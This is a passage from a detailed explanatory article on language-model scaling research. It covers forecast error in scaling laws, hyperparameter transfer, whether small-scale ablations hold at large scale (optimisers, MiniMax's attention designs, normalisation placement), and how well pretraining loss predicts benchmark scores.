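With the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. That model is eight times as large as the largest one in the fit and takes about 64 times as much compute.

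Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters gave reasonable scaling laws. This is consistent with Porian's result, because a miscount can shift the recommended balance between parameters and text and still leave the loss forecast reasonably accurate. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 percent, but a rough law was visible without it.

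All this tuning is needed because good settings are rare in small models. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one in that range at the smaller size, and 73 percent at the larger. With so few tries, the small models' losses are too high by amounts that vary from size to size, and the pattern disappears.

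These shares depend on the range of settings the researchers sampled. Their learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.1, which is very wide, so a developer who starts from settings that already work well can probably manage with fewer runs. But that developer risks repeating Kaplan's mistake, because settings that work well for large models may work badly for small ones.

### Why distant forecasts diverge

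Tuning makes the law visible, but extrapolation still magnifies whatever error is left. In the worked example, suppose the 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.06 instead of 3.04, because of an unlucky random start or slightly imperfect tuning. The drops are now 0.60 and 0.34, so each is 0.567 times the one before, and the forecasts change as follows:

| Parameters | Forecast if the measured loss is 3.04 | Forecast if it is 3.06 | Difference |
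|---|---|---|---|
| 640 million | 2.82 | 2.87 | 0.04 |
| 10 billion | 2.62 | 2.70 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 2.50 | 2.62 | 0.12 |

Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 small runs, and the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely between samples. An error of 0.02 quadruples by 10 billion parameters, which is why the laws diverged.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare two recipes. If both follow the simple law from the example, the predicted difference between them is

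L₁ − L₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂) + (K₁/p^α₁ − K₂/p^α₂)

As *p* grows, the second bracket shrinks towards zero, leaving only the difference between the two irreducible losses. Small models give very little information about the irreducible loss because most of the curve's flattening happens at larger sizes. The two forecast columns in the table could come from two runs of the same recipe. In that case, a developer who trusted them would wrongly conclude that one recipe was clearly better.

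Lourie and colleagues compared two placements for the normalisation layers and found that the one that looked better at large sizes could change depending on whether they let the two scaling laws have different irreducible losses. Forcing both laws to share one value removes much of the noise. This assumption is reasonable if the irreducible loss comes from the text itself and both models could in principle learn everything else, but small runs can't confirm it. It is safer to compare recipes near the model sizes that researchers have actually trained.

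Error bars only partly solve the problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a forecast's uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and that having to estimate the irreducible loss increases it further. Standard error bars also assume that the formula is right. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested 95 percent intervals on simulated data resembling the Pythia models and found that, beyond the range of the fit, they contained the true values only 61 percent of the time.

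A better formula may reduce that part of the error. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a scaling law called Farseer and reports that it extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. But even the right formula would not remove the sampling error that made Lourie's fits diverge.

### Carrying hyperparameters to the large model

Scaling laws like these predict the loss of a well-tuned model, so a forecast comes true only if the developer finds good hyperparameters for the large run. Trying hundreds of settings at full scale would take too much compute. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict how a given setting would perform on larger models, but even their best method had a typical error of about 0.08 bits per character at 268 million parameters, roughly 18 times the error of their forecast for the best setting.

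With hyperparameter transfer, a developer can choose settings for a large model without predicting its loss. The developer rescales the training procedure so that the best settings stay about the same as the model grows, then tunes a small model and reuses its settings for the large one. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

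μP deals with changes in width, the number of values that each layer passes on for every token. In a wider layer, more inputs feed into each output. If training changes every parameter by the same amount as before, those small changes add up to a larger change in the output, and a learning rate that worked well in the narrow model may be too high. μP therefore scales the initial parameters according to width and divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by it. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the large model with a width of 2,048 uses 0.001 in those layers.

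*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that μP keeps the size of each update roughly constant relative to the layer's parameters. Researchers validated μP on transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters and later studied it on models with up to 10 billion.

The original method accounts only for width, but large models also differ from small ones in other ways. Later work extended it to depth, the number of layers. Training length has been harder to account for, because developers usually train larger models on more text. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings for a short run must be adjusted for a longer one.

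Marin's Delphi recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens. For the 600-billion-token run in Marin's forecast, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research suggests that μP helps mainly early in training. Making the benefit last also requires changing the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

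The theory is also less complete than the practice. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the best learning rate may settle down as models get wider without transfer being fast, so a small model's best setting could still be some way from the large model's. The paper studies the case where width and training length grow together, which is harder to analyze, in shallow linear networks that are far simpler than language models.

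Developers can also skip the rescaling and fit scaling laws that predict the best hyperparameters for a larger model. Porian and colleagues did this for batch size and learning rate, using models with 5 to 108 million parameters, and applied the results to models with up to 901 million. Lourie and colleagues think both approaches work reasonably well because slightly wrong settings do little harm to a large model's performance.

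## Do improvements found in small runs survive at large scale?

Many improvements to a model's architecture or training method keep their value as models grow, but some fade and others become a disadvantage. Developers can't tell these cases apart by testing at one small size. They therefore test changes in stages, moving only those that do well in cheap runs to more expensive ones.

### From a single change to the full run

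Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the stages for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that the company, best known for hosting open AI models, trained on 11 trillion tokens:

1. Start from a baseline, meaning an existing design and settings that already work well.
2. Change one thing, train again and compare. For most architecture tests, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100 chips about a day and a half.
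3. If the change helps, add it to the baseline and test the next change against the new version, because changes can interact.
4. Test closer to the final model. The team also ran ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model, with 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion.
5. Start the final run.

By the usual formula for estimating compute, each smaller test used about 1/700 as much as the final run, and each larger one about 1/110. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which took 115,200 GPU-hours in total, compared with 276,480 for the final run.

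Hugging Face counts a change as derisked if tests show that it either improves the abilities the developer wants or brings some other benefit, such as faster inference, without hurting performance too much. The lack of serious harm is harder to establish with small runs, because they may fail to detect it.

For much larger models, even a short run at full size costs too much. Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, so only 32 billion parameters are active for any one token. According to Hugging Face, the Kimi team ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active.

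MiniMax used a somewhat larger proxy for its M2 model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company tested splitting the experts into more, smaller ones, using a model with 2 billion active parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.6 to 24.1, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed. Checking the result at full size would have meant pretraining M2 twice, and M2 took nearly 300 times as much compute as the test.

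Hugging Face rules out any change that hurts a small model, but wants a reasonably long test before it trusts one that helps.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of changes by converting each benefit into compute. A change's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit without the change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of scale, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C).

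Suppose the reducible loss, which is the part above the irreducible loss, is proportional to C^(−0.05). A change that cuts it by 1 percent is then worth

(1/0.99)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.99)^20 ≈ 1.22

times the compute. In absolute terms, this is a tiny difference. If the total loss is 2.5 and the irreducible loss is 1.9, then 1 percent of the reducible loss is 0.006. If the irreducible loss is really 1.7, the same drop of 0.006 is worth only 16 percent more compute instead of 22.

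The exponent matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their own models, which makes a 1 percent cut equivalent to 11 percent more compute. They also cite an exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's work, which used different text and split it into tokens differently. With that exponent, the same cut is equivalent to 7 percent more compute. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore hard to interpret without the scaling law used to calculate it.

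The gain can also change with scale. Suppose the reducible loss is K₁/C^a₁ with the old method and K₂/C^a₂ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a₂) × C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new method has a larger exponent, and shrinks if it has a smaller one. The table assumes that the old method's exponent is 0.05 and shows a change that has the same effect in a small test as using 1.4 times the compute.

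| New method's exponent | Gain in the small test | Gain at 100 times the compute | Gain at 10,000 times | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Constant |
| 0.055 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | Growing |
| 0.0475 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.86 | Shrinking, then reversed |

A gain below 1 means the change wastes compute. In the last row, the benefit disappears at about 600 times the compute of the small test, although the exponents differ by only 5 percent. Small runs are often too noisy to measure an exponent that precisely.

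### Architectures whose advantage grows

Gundlach and colleagues looked for these patterns in the history of language models. They compared a modern transformer with a version whose activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule were returned to earlier forms, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Both versions had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the four changes together seem to bring a roughly constant gain. Most of the individual changes they tested were worth less than a factor of 2.

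By contrast, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. At a reducible loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

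When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers yields a 352-fold gain. Replacing Kaplan's scaling law with Hoffmann's multiplies that by 3.7, a factor they calculated from the two laws and did not measure. Together these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total at 22,000-fold. At the smallest scale, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test.

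The direction of this effect seems more certain than its size. The large figures come from extrapolating a trend from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a slightly different exponent for LSTMs would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

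*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the evidence is conclusive that past progress favoured large scales, but offers another explanation for this pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might have found more improvements that help small models.

The same paper describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until compute grows past A, so a small test of them would show no benefit.

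Hugging Face's rule of dropping whatever hurts a small model could discard methods that would help a large one. Suppose a new method needs 25 percent more compute than the old one in a small test, a gain of 0.8, but has an exponent of 0.05 where the old one has 0.045. It would match the old one at about nine times the compute of the test, and at 10,000 times it would be twice as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure a case of it. The rule still makes sense for a team that can test only a fraction of its ideas, provided such methods are rare. But a team won't find out how rare they are unless it tests at two or more sizes and looks at the trend.

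### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

An optimiser is the procedure that calculates how much to change each parameter at every training step. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer ones such as Muon and Soap treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Many papers claim that a new optimiser trains models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. They calculated a new optimiser's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the new optimiser used. The best speed-up fell from about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained with Muon, one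 of the new optimisers, averaged 67.0 percent on benchmarks, compared with 67.2 percent for AdamW.

Even the 1.1 figure probably overstates the advantage, because it is based only on token counts. Matrix-based optimisers can also need up to about 10 percent more computation per step, which would cancel most of that advantage.

Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon. The fit predicts that Muon's shrinking advantage over AdamW will become a slight disadvantage at 7 billion parameters. This forecast extrapolates from models at most a sixth of that size and covers only runs with about 20 tokens per parameter. In the experiments up to 520 million parameters, the speed-up from matrix-based optimisers such as Muon grew when the models trained on more text.

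Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 480 per active parameter. Its success doesn't contradict the forecast, since the conditions were so different. It also doesn't show how much Muon helped, because measuring that would require a matching run with AdamW.

The measured drop in Muon's advantage may also be too large. Searching for the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken a lot of compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted them from smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and its loss was within 0.003 of the best. If the predicted settings for Muon were a little worse than that, the real drop would be smaller.

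Some of the speed-ups claimed for new optimisers were never real, because the baseline was badly tuned. Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in a recipe that many optimiser papers use as their baseline for a model with about 100 million parameters. AdamW then trained up to twice as fast, which matches the gain that several of those papers claim for a new method. Small models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, so a badly tuned baseline will tend to produce a false gain that fades with size, and it will look as though a good idea failed to scale.

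Comparing unfinished runs can also give the wrong ranking, because the loss curves of two optimisers may cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Methods such as successive halving, which drop options partway through, may therefore drop the better one.

Batch size can also affect which optimiser does best. In a similar study from the same year, Semenov and colleagues found that Muon did worse than two optimisers that average out noise in the training signal. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, where noise is a bigger problem, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches are usually convenient for a researcher with only a few chips, but Kimi K2's training used batches of 67 million tokens. An optimiser may therefore win in a small run because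 it reduces noise that isn't a problem in the large one.

### Cheaper attention at MiniMax

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. With full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. More efficient designs skip or compress some of these comparisons, and their developers want to show that the model loses no important abilities.

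MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, which takes less compute, and MiniMax thought it had shown that this hybrid performed as well as full attention alone. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrid models looked just as good as full-attention models on the benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, he writes, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

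The company then developed proxy measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun says nobody had tested whether those measures would still track real performance at an even larger scale. For M2, MiniMax went back to full attention.

Before settling on it, the company tried another hybrid, in which some layers use a sliding window and can only reach nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares the two designs at M2's full size:

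| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Both versions were as large as the final model, so size can't explain why MMLU and MATH didn't show the difference. Those benchmarks use short texts, where a sliding window loses little. A developer who relied on them would have drawn the wrong conclusion at any scale. The apparent failure to scale in MiniMax's account may therefore be partly due to a poor choice of proxy outcome.

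After some post-training, the hybrid scored 50.2 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 54.7 percent for full attention. But it was ahead on a few shorter tasks, so even the expensive comparison gave mixed results.

A weakness of the experiment is that MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention, rather than training them from scratch. Sun thinks the patterns a model uses to retrieve distant information form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. If he is right, the result reflects the conversion more than the design itself.

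Xiaomi had more success with a related design. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that a sliding-window hybrid matched or beat full attention once the model could learn to give little or no attention to any token when none was needed. Sun denies that this feature, known as an attention sink, explains MiniMax's failure. Outsiders can't easily tell why the two companies' results differ, because their models and training differ in many other ways.

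MiniMax has since moved away from full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and lets the model attend to only 16 blocks at a time. The company trained a model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens using this design, and another using full attention. The two performed about equally well on benchmarks, but for a text of a million tokens, sparse attention needed 28 times less attention compute per token.

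MiniMax then used the design in its M3 model. M3 has about 428 billion parameters and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The test model was about a quarter of M3's size, so its results required much less extrapolation than those of most ablations, but testing at that size was very expensive.

### Where to put the normalisation layers

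The original 2017 transformer applied normalisation after adding each layer's output to the signal (post-norm), which made training delicate. A year later, researchers moved the normalisation to the layer's input (pre-norm). In a 2019 comparison, pre-norm did better in most settings, but post-norm did better for translation with plenty of training data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 largely settled the matter in favour of pre-norm.

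Lourie and colleagues revisited the question by training 1,535 small models. Of these, 1,151 used post-norm (511 with 4 million parameters, 512 with 34 million and 128 with 134 million). The other 384 used pre-norm, with 128 models at each size. The researchers fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them against the largest.

Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the range tested. Extrapolating the fitted curves beyond that range predicts that post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design has its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm stays ahead if both share one.

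An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose design A has losses of 4.00, 3.40 and 3.04 at 10, 40 and 160 million parameters, and design B has 4.10, 3.47 and 3.08. B is worse at every size, but the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.04.

| Assumption | B's irreducible loss | A's loss at 10 billion | B's loss at 10 billion | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each design has its own irreducible loss | 2.45 | 2.62 | 2.60 | B |
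| Both share A's irreducible loss | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.63 | A |

The measured losses are the same in both fits, but the gap narrows in the first because B's loss is approaching a lower limit than the other design's, and in the second because both are approaching the same limit.

Checking against a larger model might not help, because in the real experiment both ways of fitting predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because it did better where they had data, and partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size. These seem like stronger reasons than the extrapolation, since a design that is better in theory is of little use if developers can't find settings that make it work.

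### Faults that appear only in large runs

Some problems appear suddenly at large scale rather than as a gradual trend. Hugging Face ran ablations before SmolLM3's final run, but still had to restart that run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at scale. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, as much compute as 150 of the small tests.

The company also mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer across several chips. The small ablations couldn't have caught such a bug, because a model with 1 billion parameters fits on one chip and the team had tensor parallelism switched off.

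Sun describes a similar case at MiniMax. During reinforcement learning on M1, a model that used Lightning Attention, the team ran into serious problems with numerical precision. Computers round the numbers in a network to save memory and time, and Lightning Attention was far more sensitive to this rounding than full attention. Sun writes that reanalysing the method with that experience in mind clarified a great deal, and that such problems are often much harder to discover than to solve.

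Changes can also interact, so their combined gain can differ from the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they got a total gain over LSTMs of 21.7x. With all the improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9x. A developer who adds ten separately tested changes to a final run should therefore expect a smaller gain than the separate results suggest. Hugging Face avoids some of this problem by adding each successful change to the baseline, so that later changes are tested together with it. This doesn't account for other things that vary, such as the training data. Sun warns that when a company keeps updating its data, an experiment on last month's mixture might give the opposite result today.

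A small test that measures only efficiency can also undervalue a change that prevents failures. Gundlach and colleagues note that some forms of normalisation save little compute but make training much more stable. A developer who ranked changes by compute-equivalent gain might leave out such normalisation and discover the instability only in the large run.

Researchers can look for some of these faults by stressing a small model, for example with a learning rate well above the best one or with coarser rounding. Lourie's random search partly did this, because it included many extreme settings. With pre-norm, the results increasingly clustered around the best loss as the models grew. With post-norm, a second group of runs remained stuck at a worse loss. Much deeper post-norm networks had already proved difficult to train, and the search showed signs of this problem in models with at most 134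 million parameters. Such tests find only faults that someone has thought to provoke, and they would not have found the bug in tensor parallelism.

Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, gave an interviewer two reasons for laboratories to keep training large models while they do research on small ones. He said that a team that only improves its small runs may drift away from methods that will scale, and that large runs provide information it can't get any other way.

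## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a more capable model?

A lower pretraining loss usually means a more capable model if the models being compared were trained on the same text and haven't been fine-tuned. If their training data differs, the model with the lower loss may be worse at the tasks that matter. Loss is also a poor predictor of when a particular ability will appear. In one well-documented case, longer pretraining improved the base model but made it worse after fine-tuning.

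### From compute to loss to test score

To forecast a large model's benchmark score, researchers often predict its loss first and then convert that loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* for two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They based the forecasts on 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two large models.

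The predicted loss is a task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer to each question, averaged over bytes instead of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the model computes the same average for every option, and the option with the lowest loss counts as its answer.

For PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical situations, the small models gave these formulas for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

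task loss L = 0.72 + 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15

accuracy = 1 − 0.46 / (1 + e^(−5.03 × (L − 0.96)))

The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It gives an accuracy of 54 percent, close to guessing, when the loss is very high, and approaches 100 percent as the loss falls. The table shows both calculations for the smallest and largest of the small models and for the 7-billion-parameter target.

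| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Text term | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 61% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 74% |
| 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 81% |

The researchers' own forecast, which used unrounded coefficients, missed the large model's measured score by 0.8 points. Their forecasts were within about 2 points on four of the eight benchmarks, but 10 to 11 points too low on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

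An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score more where the curve that converts loss to accuracy is steeper. With the fitted curves for the 7-billion-parameter model, a loss forecast that is 0.05 too high lowers the predicted score by about 2 points on CommonsenseQA but by about 8 on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. The conversion also tended to be less accurate on benchmarks where a small model's task loss fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints.

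Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with ordinary validation loss on web text. The average error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 3.6 to 2.2 points, mostly because forecasts improved greatly on the two ARC benchmarks. But the errors grew on MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers still prefer task loss because these two benchmarks have by far the most questions and so give the most trustworthy comparison.

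### Equal loss on the same training data

A conversion from loss to score is most useful if it also holds for other recipes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which design choices change it. For any one recipe, they found that the loss on benchmark answers follows the loss on ordinary text:

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

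The two E terms are irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, its learning rate or how much text it reads at once left the results on the same curve. Changing the training data shifted the results a lot, while even replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward, had little effect.

Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, show the pattern. All four have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that none of them trained on. The last three columns give the loss on correct answers.

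| Architecture | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| Llama (transformer) | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| Llama (transformer) | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

All four models have about the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but their task scores differ depending on their training data. The two trained on C4, a collection of web pages, are better at HellaSwag and PIQA, while the two trained on The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, are better at MMLU. Models trained on the same dataset score close to each other on every task, except that the two C4 models differ on MMLU.

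Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same loss on benchmark answers, but such models don't necessarily have the same abilities. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. They also mention that adding layers to a model during training breaks the pattern. The models they tested read at most about 3,000 tokens at a time, so the result is little evidence about long documents. For example, a loss averaged over short texts would probably have missed the weakness of MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid, which showed up mainly on long texts.

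In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues take the stronger view that capability depends on loss alone once the data is fixed. They argue that researchers can therefore improve a model without knowing which abilities come with which loss. If one design reaches every loss with less compute than another, it also reaches the loss required for any given ability with less compute. This seems right for most changes to architecture or optimiser, but the direct evidence on accuracy, including their check of two normalisation designs, comes from small models and easy benchmarks.

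When models are trained on different data, the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both large collections of text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on program code, the C4 models reached good scores at a higher loss than the RedPajama models.

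### Why scores are less regular than losses

Lourie, Hu and Cho also reexamined 46 tasks from a well-known study of how scores improve as loss falls. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

The 39 percent is the share of tasks on which a developer could have forecast the score with a simple curve, not the share on which lower loss helps. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular because the jump is hard to extrapolate, even though the better models score higher.

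The shape of the curve can also depend on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study that used some of the same training data, and three of them looked different there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave the models more answer options. The number of options may not be the cause, because the studies also differed in several other ways. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. The CommonsenseQA result is more worrying, since more data of the same kind wouldn't obviously fix it.

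Part of the irregularity comes from changes in the probabilities of wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 0.1 percent. A larger model gives them 0.6 and 0.9 percent. The right answer is three times as likely as before, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how well the result on each question correlated with training compute at successive steps in calculating a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the probability by the total for all the available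 options. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

A smoother score, such as the Brier score, doesn't solve this problem. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (100 percent for the right answer and 0 for the rest), so it changes gradually. But it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found it no easier to predict than the right answer's share of the probability.

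Bhagia and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong options into account. Converting this loss to accuracy gave a somewhat smaller average error, 2.75 percent instead of 3.6, but the loss was harder to use in a forecast. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83 percent as this loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65, so a tiny error in the predicted loss became a large error in the predicted score. On MMLU, the full forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 18.3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent using the plain task loss. Measures closer to the real score seem to be harder to extrapolate.

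### Abilities that small models don't show

On some benchmarks, every small model scores zero or does no better than guessing. Researchers call an ability emergent if it shows no sign below a certain scale and then appears. Simple arithmetic can produce this effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right, and each token has the same chance of being right:

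| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

The model improves a lot between the first two rows, but a hundred-question test would barely detect the lower score. Measuring the probability of the right answer would show the progress throughout.

Heineman and colleagues tested this idea on the models trained on 25 bodies of text. They replaced each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte the model needed to encode the correct answer, which is a form of task loss. The table gives the decision accuracy of using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

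| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (physical situations) | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60% | 62% |

On the maths benchmarks, the usual score predicted no better than chance, but the continuous measure was a strong predictor. It helped little or not at all on PIQA and SQuAD. On SQuAD, it also raised the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's performance from 7.6 to 27.8 percent, although forecasts improved on 73 percent of all benchmarks.

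The gains in decision accuracy are less impressive than they look. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and the large models, so the 90 percent for Minerva MATH appears to mean that small models predict which large model will assign a higher probability to the correct solutions. That model may not solve more problems, and a billion-parameter model solves too few for its score to predict whether it will.

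Changing the format of a question can also make small models' results more informative. When Bhagia and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter, small models scored at chance, but the same questions gave useful results when the researchers compared the losses of the full answers. The large models also scored at chance at first. Their accuracy then rose sharply on every task at the same time, at around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

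By the usual formula, both points correspond to 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is six or seven times the compute of the largest small model. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, but one near this level would explain why the small models never reached that point. To forecast scores in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the large runs, taken a quarter to halfway through training. The MMLU forecasts were within half a point, but a test that requires up to half of the full run is not inexpensive.

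### Longer pretraining can hurt after fine-tuning

All of these comparisons measure models straight after pretraining, but the public uses models that have also been post-trained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

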